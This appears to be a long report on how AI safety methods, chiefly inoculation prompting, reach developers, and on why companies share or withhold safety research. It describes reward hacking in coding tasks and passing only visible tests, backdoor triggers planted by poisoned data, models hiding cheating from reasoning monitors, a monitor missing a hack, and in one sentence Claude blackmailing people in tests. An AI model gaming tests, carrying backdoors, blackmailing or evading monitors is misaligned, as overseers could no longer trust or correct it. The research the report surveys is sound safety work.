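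The other group, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), tested the idea with invented associations. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to the training prompts was about as effective at keeping the model from picking up Spanish as telling it that it always speaks Spanish. "You are Alice" was less effective at preventing capitals, so the method was not reliable.

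Wichers and colleagues also put the request for bad behavior in front of good training answers. This didn't significantly harm the skills they were training in any of their settings, though one might expect it to teach a model to ignore its instructions. In a separate test, instruction-following got worse after training on Reddit posts, but not after training on code.

In the discussion under *Inoculation prompting*, the post that announced both papers, one of the researchers said this had changed their view. The original theory was that the added sentence turned cheating into obedience, so the model still did as it was told. The researcher now thought that the sentence is an instruction to do something worse than the training data contains, so training creates no pressure to strengthen a cheating character the model already learned in pretraining. That was somewhat disappointing, because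 a method that worked as first theorized might have protected against more kinds of misbehavior.

### What the two papers tested

Wichers and colleagues trained small open models by imitation, on data that taught a useful skill together with a bad habit.

| Model | Skill | Bad habit | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2, 7 billion parameters | Solving coding problems | Writing code that only passes the test | With two of four prompts, the model solved more problems than before training, though every training answer cheated |
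| Llama 3, 8 billion | Rating restaurant reviews | Rating a review higher because it mentions ambiance | The best prompt restored most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma, 2 billion | Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Most prompts that treated the user as right reduced agreement, usually with a small loss of skill |
| Qwen 2, 7 billion | Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Harassment | Four of five prompts reduced harassment more than a safety instruction added after training |

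The wording could matter a lot. In the divisor task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it work much worse.

Tan and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, trained through OpenAI's service for customizing models. They were especially interested in *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may start expressing hostility to humans. They produced this effect with three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broader misbehavior in all three cases. The models kept the narrow habits they were trained on, such as writing insecure code.

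The group also tried the method against a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behavior. They mixed 6,000 examples of secure code with 6,000 examples of insecure code that each had a special marker in the user's prompt. A developer whose data was poisoned this way might not know the marker, but a prompt saying that the model is malicious only when it sees "an unusual token" still largely disabled the trigger. Simply calling the model evil was much less effective, presumably because that describes only half of the data.

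Both papers tested the method only in training by imitation, although developers worry about reward hacking mainly in reinforcement learning. The Tan paper's 2025 title uses "suppress" to describe what the method can do to traits. *Inoculation Prompting*, the 2026 version at the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses "reduce" instead, which fits the results better.

### Fellows, trainees and a nonprofit

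Nevan Wichers ran the main experiments for one paper, and Aram Ebtekar worked on the theory. Both were in the Anthropic Fellows Program, through which Anthropic supports safety projects by outside researchers. Five of their co-authors came from ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, a training program for new safety researchers. The project's advisers were Fabien Roger and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research, and Henry Sleight of Constellation, a research center.

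Daniel Tan's group worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit, with grants from Open Philanthropy, Foresight and the Cooperative AI Foundation. None of those grants came from a frontier developer, though the group thanked Marks for feedback. Some members were also affiliated with University College London, McGill University and the UK AI Security Institute.

The groups found out about each other too late to merge the projects, so they agreed to release their papers together and use the name Tan's group had proposed. Two start-ups in the same position would have had good reasons to race for a patent or investors' attention. According to the announcement, everyone involved cared more about the method's impact than personal credit.

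A company can gain know-how from a fellowship without hiring anyone. Roger and Marks, both Anthropic employees, advised the fellows during the project, so they knew which prompts had failed before outsiders could read about the successful ones. With RLHF, people had to change employers to bring that kind of knowledge to Anthropic.

### How Claude's training came to include it

In November 2025, Anthropic published MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues' study of reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning it uses for its products. The model they trained for the study also misbehaved in other ways, though inconsistently. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation prompting reduced this emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. For a developer, the November study was stronger evidence than the October papers because it used reinforcement learning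 on a large commercial developer's own training tasks, although it was still an experiment and not production use.

Anthropic had used inoculation prompting in production by February 2026. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the technique among the company's measures against reward hacking and says that Anthropic applied it "in our highest-risk settings". The report links to the blog post in which Wichers and colleagues had presented their work four months earlier.

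The training tasks where Anthropic used inoculation prompts included some math problems. Anthropic had an earlier Claude model rate each of its training tasks from 0 to 100 for whether it might encourage a model to seek power. No task scored above 18, and math tasks with an inoculation prompt scored highest.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described the method as a "backup mitigation" in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The company's main defenses were fixing tasks that rewarded cheating and monitoring the training. It used inoculation prompting to limit the damage from any cheating those defenses missed.

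It is hard to tell how much the method improved Claude. Anthropic observed about as much reward hacking in Opus 4.6 as in earlier models, despite a large increase in reinforcement learning, but it had also taken many other measures. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) wrote in November that the method was in production use as far as they could tell, citing only these two Claude models as examples.

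Anthropic adopted inoculation prompting without buying it, drawing partly on research it had supported and partly on outside work. The company funded and advised the fellows, so its use of their work resembles OpenAI's use of its own RLHF research. Tan's group, which supplied the name and much of the evidence, worked outside Anthropic on philanthropic grants. Both groups released their code, and any other developer can add a sentence to its prompts without permission. The Center on Long-Term Risk received no license fee, and in December 2025 it was appealing to donors.

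Anthropic might also have found the method soon without either paper. Earlier in 2025, researchers had noticed that training on insecure code did not cause emergent misalignment when the prompts requested the code for educational purposes. In October, a third group, which included Wichers and two of the trainees from that project, published a version for reinforcement learning. Alex Cloud, a member of this third group, was also an author of Anthropic's November study. Because so many people were close to the same idea, each paper probably sped up adoption by a few months at most.

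### Leaks, backdoors and stronger models

Inoculation seems to hide bad behavior more than remove it. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment with a prompt that only mentioned the security of the model's code. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when prompted to. Riché and colleagues found that even a prompt forbidding the behavior could trigger it if the wording was close enough to the inoculation prompt, so a developer could create a backdoor by accident.

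Their remedy was to replace the sentence with an *inoculation adapter*, a small set of extra parameters trained to produce the bad behavior. The developer attaches it while training the model on the flawed data, then throws it away. Users have no sentence to type, and the basic version produced far fewer surprising backdoors. The adapter also worked for behavior that no prompt could produce, such as writing in a cipher the model had never seen. Across nine setups, it suppressed bad traits strongly but kept less of the useful ones than inoculation prompting did. The results were too uncertain to say how much better adapters are overall.

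Other researchers kept the prompt but mixed in clean examples without the request for bad behavior, which narrows the backdoors and protects the useful traits (*Don't Inoculate Everything*, 2026). Africa and Holmes replaced the English request with a new token. They taught a model what the token meant, then deleted it before release so that users could not type it.

They compared the two approaches on the same kind of coding data as Wichers and colleagues, using models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows how often, in percent, each model wrote code that passed only the visible test.

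| Model | No inoculation | English request and clean examples | The same, when a user types the request | New token | The same, when a user types the English request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96.3 | 4.9 | 75.6 | 4.4 | 29.7 |
| Gemma | 98.5 | 5.3 | 80.1 | 5.4 | 73.7 |
| OLMo | 87.1 | 5.7 | 80.9 | 5.6 | 10.4 |

Both approaches nearly eliminated cheating in ordinary use. In two of the models, the token also made cheating much harder to bring back. Gemma had cheated on request in 97 percent of cases before any of this training, so there was little for the token to protect. The token failed against sycophancy and harassment. Putting the token back restored the bad behavior, at least in the tests on reckless sports advice.

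In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke, who had both worked on the Tan paper, raised a separate criticism about the measurements. They examined seven setups and argued that a model may tie what it learns to any fixed sentence in its training prompts, whatever the sentence means, and then show less of it when the sentence is gone. This could explain part of the benefit, and it could weaken useful traits too. It can't be the whole explanation, because Wichers and colleagues also tried irrelevant instructions, such as not to write any code in C#, and these worked much worse.

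It's also unclear whether the method will work on more capable models, which may find ways to cheat that nobody thought to describe. A general instruction to get reward by any means would cover those too, but one of the researchers reported that such instructions worked less well than specific ones, and took this as evidence against the hope that a single sentence could protect future models. Africa and Holmes's coding tests don't resolve this, because the researchers knew in advance which kind of cheating to describe.

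In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers it trains on, so a prompt that asks for cheating may produce more of it. The third group's version, recontextualization, avoids this by having the model write its answers under a prompt that discourages cheating, then training it on them under a prompt that permits cheating. When Anthropic tested the monitoring of Mythos Preview's training, the monitor failed to flag one reward hack because an inoculation prompt had described it as permissible.

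### Leaving written reasoning alone

Some safety practices consist of not doing something. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can read it for signs of cheating. If the developer penalizes a model whenever its reasoning mentions a cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by continuing to cheat without mentioning it, and the developer loses a warning sign. Safety researchers have publicly advised developers against such penalties since at least 2025. In October 2026, Google explained why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

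Nobody can sell this practice or raise money to produce it. A developer adopts it by reading the advice and leaving a signal out of its training. Outsiders learn of the change only if the developer tells them.

It still takes care to avoid training models against monitors that read their reasoning or activations. Anthropic reported in April that it avoids this, with two exceptions. It had used a tool that could see the reasoning to filter some training examples from earlier models. And a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the programs that calculate rewards in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, mostly in computer use and office work. The company thought the error might have made the model better at keeping secrets, but did not know.

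The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning) adds that a different error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing the earlier error.

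## Safety research that companies keep to themselves

Any developer can try inoculation prompting, because the people who tested it published their results. Companies also do safety research that they never publish, but outsiders can't tell how much. The evidence comes mostly from staff accounts, one newspaper investigation and counts of published papers.

### What insiders have said

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher there said that over several years it had become harder to get approval to publish, especially for work that pointed out a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee remembered more freedom on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people until OpenAI disbanded it in 2024.

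A prominent Anthropic researcher said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if that hurt it commercially, though some work stayed internal. In 2025 another Anthropic researcher said that staff were generally free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. These accounts come from a handful of mostly anonymous people, each of whom probably saw only part of a company.

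In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists had described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals to publish and that some papers faced a six-month embargo. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers completely, including comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Researchers also said the company had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

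The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, a much broader category than safety, and DeepMind has continued to publish safety research, including the 2026 paper on Gemini's misuse probes. But a safety test that exposes a flaw in Gemini is the kind of result such a policy would cover.

In a case from November 2026, Anthropic explained why it had withheld evidence from a report by METR, which had used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the published version, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as removing "confidential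 information that could accelerate other AI developers."

METR could still publish its main conclusions, including that it saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR on this. Mowshowitz (2026) complained about the redaction in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but credited Anthropic for allowing the study at all and suggested that Congress demand the full report.

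The redacted evidence concerned the speed of AI development, not methods for making models safer, so it reveals little about whether Anthropic keeps such methods to itself. The company had been more open about whether its models might sabotage its work. Anthropic redacted five passages from the public version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 but let METR read them for its review (METR, 2026). Earlier in 2026, METR also assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no redactions mattered to its conclusions.

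### Counting what companies publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted the safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They looked through the companies' websites and searched for safety-related words in paper titles on arXiv, the main free archive for machine-learning papers. They found 80 papers and assigned each to one topic.

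| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better training from human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability (working out what a model's internal numbers mean) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs about behavior | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous skills | 2 |
| Misbehaving models built for study | 1 |
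| Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

The count missed a good deal of published work. A researcher who checked the data found that it included only about half of DeepMind's interpretability papers, mostly because the missing papers' titles lacked the right words and the company's website didn't link to them. The table is also out of date. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to build misbehaving models for study, but Anthropic built such models for its November 2025 paper on reward hacking.

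Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made a larger count in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research with a language model's help, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. When several institutions had worked on a paper, they divided it among the institutions according to how many authors each had.

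On that basis, safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which withhold some of their safety research, were each cited far more for this work than any of the universities.

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that institutions of both kinds published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at DeepMind. The drop at DeepMind fits the Financial Times report, but DeepMind was also shifting from research to making a product, and product teams may write fewer papers. The counts cover all generative AI research, so safety publications might not have fallen at all.

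Their database also has gaps. It omits the main InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations by then, and system cards, the kind of document in which OpenAI disclosed its activation classifiers. The count ends in March 2025, so it can't show what happened after DeepMind's restrictions became public.

Measuring how much research companies keep secret requires knowing how much they did in total, which even a perfect count of published papers would not show. Eighty papers from three companies could be nearly everything they had worth publishing, or a tenth of it.

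### Why a company might not publish

Most unpublished work probably stays unpublished because writing a paper can take weeks, many results are small or negative, and the team would often rather start the next experiment. These reasons can't explain an embargo, since a paper held for six months pending permission is usually already finished.

A wish to stay ahead of competitors explains the embargo better. But companies sometimes publish safety methods that would save competitors money. Anthropic, for example, described the probe-based filter that made its safeguards much cheaper to run. It may have lost little, because a competitor would still have to train probes for its own model.

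Concern for reputation can lead a company to publish safety research or to withhold it. Delaney and colleagues point out that a good name for safety helps a company attract staff and customers. But when Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had blackmailed people in tests, it got a lot of hostile coverage, which a company that kept quiet about similar results would have avoided. Companies therefore have a reason to publish solutions and withhold evidence of problems, and the accounts from OpenAI and DeepMind both fit that pattern.

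Strauss and colleagues emphasize companies' legal exposure. Records of how people use a chatbot might reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and someone suing the company could use them as evidence. Only 4 percent of company papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. But the figure was 6 percent for universities, which have much less reason to fear lawsuits over a chatbot, so liability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Liability may still affect academics indirectly, because they can't study records that companies won't release.

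Some safety research also makes AI more capable, and people dispute whether RLHF, for example, sped up AI. A company might reasonably keep such work private to avoid speeding up its competitors, but a company interested only in profit would do the same. Anthropic's stated reason for the METR redactions fits both motives, and outsiders have no good way to tell which one it acted on.

Finally, publication can help attackers. Someone who knows exactly how a filter fails can exploit the flaw until the developer fixes it. The risk depends on the subject. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research fairly safe to publish, but think some work on resisting attacks is safer to keep private. The risk of helping attackers is a strong reason to withhold a working attack but a weaker one to withhold a general method of defense, and Google published the weaknesses of its probes.

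### How crash data became a company asset

Like AI companies, makers of self-driving cars have safety knowledge that their competitors could use. If one company shared its recording of a near-crash with, say, an oddly loaded truck, the others could train their cars for the same situation. But the companies rarely share such records beyond what the law requires. In California, they report collisions on a form that contains little of the detail an engineer would need. The datasets they release voluntarily consist mostly of everyday driving.

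Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed twelve employees of self-driving car companies who worked with crash records. They found that the lack of a reason to share was a bigger obstacle than the tools for sharing. The records are expensive to prepare, and they can reveal how a company's software works and how it is improved. Even sharing between teams at the same company led to disputes.

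The interviewees also saw knowledge of how to make the cars safer as private and as an advantage for their companies. Many companies could train on the same recording, so it doesn't have to be kept private. A company that keeps it secret turns a possible public good into a club good with one member, and in practice treats it like private property.

Twelve interviews can't show how common this attitude is or whether secrecy helps the companies, but they show how safety can become something to compete on. People choosing a self-driving taxi care whether it crashes, so a company that knows how to prevent crashes has a reason to keep that knowledge from competitors. AI companies have the same reason when their safety methods reduce embarrassing answers or make agents less likely to delete a customer's files.

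Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would affect everyone than for everyday reliability, because each customer would bear only a tiny part of the harm. Competition should therefore make companies more secretive about everyday reliability than about catastrophic risks. But some methods address both. A method that stops an agent from running unauthorized programs would save a business money and might also prevent a catastrophe.

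### What secrecy costs

Suppose a company needs six months to develop a safety method and one more to write it up. If it doesn't publish, and four other companies each develop the method themselves, they spend a combined 24 months on work that the first company could have saved them with one month of writing. This somewhat exaggerates the saving, because the others would still have to adapt a published method to their own models, as Google did with probes, and because a second team that gets the same result independently helps to confirm the first.

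The delay may do more harm than the wasted work. Until a competitor has the method, it releases models without that protection, and a serious failure or successful attack could harm people who never used its products, as well as the company that kept the method to itself.

Secrets also leak. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally, and researchers take what they know to new employers. These leaks probably help another company in San Francisco much more than one in China, where several developers release powerful models that anyone can download.

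Companies have good reasons to withhold results that would mainly speed up AI development, and to withhold working attacks at least until they have fixed the flaw. Their reasons for withholding methods of defense, or tests that make a product look bad, are much weaker. But the company usually decides which category a result belongs in.

### Sharing among competitors

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit founded in 2023, lets companies share information without publishing it. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June. In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to exchange information voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

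- weaknesses in models, such as prompts that get past their safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at designing biological weapons

The agreement suits information that is dangerous to publish but useful to defenders. A company can warn five others about a new attack without telling the attackers. The agreement is less suited to spreading methods such as DPO or inoculation prompting, which fall outside the three categories.

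About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It gave no figures and didn't break down the contributions by company, so outsiders can't judge whether members share their most useful findings or only the easy ones. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers too. For now, safeguards shared this way are available only to its six members, none of which are Chinese developers.

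Law is another obstacle, because competition authorities may be suspicious when the largest companies in an industry exchange information in private. The Frontier Model Forum had to design its system to comply with antitrust law and protect trade secrets. In a May 2026 issue brief, it still called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

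### Disclosure laws and joint papers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and limit serious risks. Developers don't have to include unpublished research in these frameworks, and they can redact trade secrets. The law therefore helps outsiders find out what a developer has promised, but it may not give competitors enough detail to copy a method.

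Strauss and colleagues propose going further, with three levels of access to records of how people use AI products. University researchers would get limited samples, approved auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies would receive some legal protection in return, as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions. METR's work at Anthropic resembles the middle level, since METR examined sensitive evidence as an outsider and published a conclusion. Other developers learned little about Anthropic's methods from it.

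Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that self-driving car companies separate safety problems from their own solutions. Companies could contribute dangerous road situations to a shared simulator without revealing the software that handles them. AI developers could similarly share tests in a common format, such as Inspect's, while keeping their training methods private.

Competing companies also sometimes publish together. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped write a paper warning that developers could lose the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning. A joint paper like this spreads advice that no single company wants to follow alone. But the companies gave up little of commercial value by publishing it, so it doesn't show that they would release research that a competitor could profit from.

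### arXiv's limit on submissions

Universities, nonprofits and independent researchers rely heavily on arXiv because papers posted there are free to read long before a conference accepts them. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that AI tools had removed the practical limit on how fast people could write papers. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and those from September 2026 had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv called the rule a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

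The rule will probably stop few safety papers. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. A training program with 30 fellows would have at least 30 possible submitters. The rule most affects people who work alone and write quickly, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. They can still publish on their own websites or on forums, and developers may still find their work there. When Anthropic disclosed that it had used inoculation prompting, it linked to a blog post.

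The growing number of papers may be a bigger problem for safety researchers than arXiv's author cap. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A developer can adopt a published method only if someone there notices it, which is harder when twice as many papers appear each month as two years ago. Well-known companies can publicize their work through announcements, while an unknown researcher with a good method has to rely on the right person finding it.

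## What each measure of adoption would have recorded

Economists have spent decades measuring how public research reaches companies. Their best studies cover manufacturers and small energy firms, so the results may not fully apply to AI. But those studies draw on answers from more than a thousand research managers and on a natural experiment in grant money, and nobody has either for AI safety.

### Evidence from outside AI

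*Links and Impacts* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2002) used a 1994 survey in which research and development managers at American manufacturers rated the channels through which they learned about research at universities and government laboratories. Walsh's 2001 talk, *Survey Results on the Influence of University Research on Industrial R&D*, gave the ranking, based on 1,267 responses. Published papers came first, followed by informal contact with academics, conferences and consulting. Hiring came lower, and patents and licenses came last.

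The exception was the drug industry, where patents and licenses mattered a great deal. The journal's publisher, INFORMS, attributed this partly to drug patents protecting inventions better than patents in any other manufacturing industry (*Impact of Public Research Pervasive Across Manufacturing Sector, Says Management Science Study*, 2002). A company can learn to use DPO from the published paper, without paying for it as it would for the right to sell a patented molecule.

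Managers who valued one channel tended to value the others too. Walsh gave the example of someone who reads a paper and then arranges to talk to its author. The Tulu 2 team similarly adopted DPO and discussed it with two of its inventors.

A survey can rank channels, but it can't measure how much a funder would miss by watching only its own grantees. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, estimated this for a different Energy Department program, which gives research grants to small firms. The department puts money where it expects progress, so a rise in patents after a grant might have happened anyway. To account for this, they used the fact that some states add between 25 and 100 percent to a federal grant that a local firm wins. Myers (2023), in the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, counts six such states in 2006 and 16 in 2017. Technologies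 that happened to be popular with firms in those states received extra money. If the state policies were unrelated to the technologies' prospects, any extra patents were probably due to the money.

Myers and Lanahan compared the wording of grant topics with the wording of patents in about 10,000 technical classes. This let them look for extra patents both close to a grant's topic and further from it, without needing citations to link the patents to the grant.

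Each additional $1 million in grants led to about 2.9 patents worldwide. Grant recipients produced 0.75 of these, and other people produced the rest. A funder who counted only recipients' patents would put the cost of each patent at $1.33 million instead of about $340,000. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, which the National Academies used in a review, put this overstatement of cost at two to three times, so its exact size is uncertain. Only 37 percent of the extra patents closely matched the grant topics, and tracing citations would have found only about half of the spillovers.

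Recipients obtained a larger share of the patents by value than by number, because the grants also raised recipients' citations per patent. Myers estimates their share of the value at between 25 and 50 percent. Some of the other inventors may also have paid for what they used. Myers cites Arqué-Castells and Spulber, who warned economists in a 2022 paper against treating all such spillovers as free benefits, since firms also trade technology.

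Citations are the usual alternative to money as a measure of adoption. In *Lens or Prism?*, Roach and Cohen (2012) tested this measure on 676 industrial laboratories from the 1994 survey. They compared each laboratory manager's estimate of how many projects used public research with the number of times the laboratory's patents cited such research.

The two kinds of measure agreed well when averaged over whole industries, with a correlation as high as 0.87 (1 would be perfect agreement). For individual laboratories the correlation was at most 0.23, and at most 0.16 after allowing for differences between industries. Citations can therefore show that biotechnology relies on public research more than most industries do, but they are nearly useless for determining which of two biotechnology companies relies on it more.

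Patent citations missed some uses of public research, including what companies had learned through consulting or joint research. Laboratories that got ideas for new projects from public research cited about 21 percent more papers and other non-patent documents, but those that used it to finish existing projects did not cite significantly more. Citations also sometimes overstated use. A rise of one standard deviation in the share of staff with doctorates was associated with 17 percent more reported use of public research, but 39 percent more citations to non-patent documents. Roach and Cohen suggest that scientists with academic training may have learned to cite generously.

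None of these studies tested follow-on funding, but the National Academies' August 2026 evaluation of ARPA-E did, by comparing companies that won awards with those that applied and lost. Lowry reported that the winners gained more patents and more follow-on funding in later years. This suggests that the funding figure reflects a real effect of the awards, although the agency picks the applicants it considers most promising, which might have raised more money anyway.

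According to Grist, the evaluation also found that about 40 percent of ARPA-E grants led other companies to try to replicate a technology after a start-up had shown that it could work. Energy research therefore has some non-market diffusion of its own, and the follow-on total leaves out whatever the imitators spent. The National Academies had instructed the committee to look at benefits to downstream users, as far as the data allowed. The committee recommended that ARPA-E get better at measuring and communicating the broader impacts of its funding, including what people learned from projects that missed their milestones.

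Measures of adoption also tend to miss use inside large companies. In its 2017 assessment, the National Academies noted that a large company may apply a project's results internally, where they change the company's direction but barely show up in outside measures. Most AI safety methods are used this way.

### The seven cases side by side

The table applies six measures to the seven AI cases. The last column is a judgment based on the evidence for each case, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the research.

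| Case | Follow-on funding to the originators | Companies formed | Citations | Downloads | Documented production use | Counterfactual adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, from 2017 to ChatGPT | Almost nothing, or billions | None, or Anthropic | About 13,000 by 2025 for the InstructGPT paper alone | None for the production system, which was private | OpenAI, 2022 | Disputed: months or years |
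| Researchers' moves | $124 million for Anthropic in 2021; nothing at DeepMind | Anthropic | None for a change of job | None | Anthropic, 2023 | Probably some delay avoided |
| Free code and data | None for OpenAI's researchers | None | Published research only | 3 million a month for TRL | Meta used public comparisons for Llama 2; TRL's commercial users are unnamed | Time saved, mostly for small groups |
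| DPO | None for DPO itself | Two, in other businesses | Research papers and developers' model reports | Hidden inside TRL's figure | Mistral, 2023; Meta, 2024 | Cheaper and earlier preference training |
| Inspect and Petri | $50,000 in donations for Inspect Evals | Meridian Labs, a nonprofit | Published studies, but not private tests | Would mix testers with automated reinstallations | Borderline: many testers, but no announced change to a model | Months of work saved for Apollo |
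| Activation probes | Excludes what Google and Anthropic spent | None | Google's paper credits outside work | None: developers train their own | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | Probably modest |
| Inoculation prompting | No license fees | None | Easily missed: Anthropic linked to a blog post | None: the method is a sentence | Anthropic, 2026 | A few months at most |

Which research did best depends on the measure. Free code would rank first by downloads, and inoculation prompting would score zero. Anthropic has described using inoculation prompting to train particular Claude models, so it would rank above TRL by documented production use. Follow-on funding is close to zero unless an evaluator credits a method with the money that Anthropic or OpenAI raised.

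### RLHF at zero or in the billions

Suppose a foundation had paid for the 2017 experiments and wanted to know how much private investment had followed. If it counted only what investors gave the team to develop RLHF as a standalone product, the total would be about zero, because nobody founded a company to sell the method. If it counted investment in companies that team members later founded, it would include Anthropic, which raised $13 billion in a single round in September 2025. If it counted investment in every company whose main product relied on RLHF, it would also include the billions invested in OpenAI.

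The foundation could claim only a share of the money raised, but it would have no record showing which share to use. One percent of Anthropic's 2025 round is $130 million and 10 percent is $1.3 billion. ARPA-E avoids choosing a share by counting everything its teams raise. That is easier to defend for a battery company with one main technology than for an AI developer that also needed huge models, computers and a sales staff.

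Christiano and Habryka ran into the same problem when they argued over whether ChatGPT had led to $10 billion of additional AI investment. In the comments on his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano objected that the same reasoning would also assign large effects to GPT-3, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and many other things, and that together these effects would far exceed the variation they were supposed to explain.

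Another comment in the exchange pointed out that the sizes of such effects don't have to add up to the total variation. Suppose AI investment could easily have been $100 billion higher or lower, and that 100 independent causes were each responsible for a swing of $10 billion. Those swings add up to $1 trillion, but independent swings partly cancel out. Their typical combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is $100 billion. So a $10 billion effect for ChatGPT was at least possible.

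ARPA-E can add up its teams' follow-on funding because each dollar went to one team. A safety funder that credited RLHF, interpretability and evaluation research each with its effect on Anthropic's fundraising, then added up the results, would count the same dollars several times.

Christiano thought it would make more sense to ask how much investment RLHF had brought forward, and by how long. If RLHF brought $10 billion forward by one month, and having money a year earlier is worth 10 percent, the gain would be about $83 million, less than 1 percent of the headline figure. The one month and the 10 percent are assumptions for illustration. If the investment came a year earlier instead, the gain would be $1 billion, and the evidence on RLHF isn't precise enough to show whether the shift was a month or a year.

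### How the other measures fail

TRL's 3 million monthly downloads are the most impressive number in the table and one of the hardest to interpret. Programmers often test software on a fresh machine after every change, and each machine downloads the library again. A team that runs 100 such tests a day produces 3,000 downloads a month. A large company might download the library once, keep an internal copy and run it on thousands of processors. A hobby project that runs tests often can therefore record more downloads than a frontier developer.

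Citations have the faults that Roach and Cohen found in patents. A paper that lists DPO among methods it didn't use adds as much to the count as Meta's report on Llama 3, which was trained with DPO. Frontier developers employ many people with doctorates, who may cite more than they use, but the know-how a new employee brings leaves no citation. Citation counts also rise with the number of papers. arXiv's monthly submissions doubled in the two years to September 2026, so a method that held a constant share of researchers' attention might get twice as many citations. A company that publishes less also cites less, even if it uses more outside research.

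Counting new companies mostly records what talented people did next, as with the two that DPO's academic supervisors co-founded.

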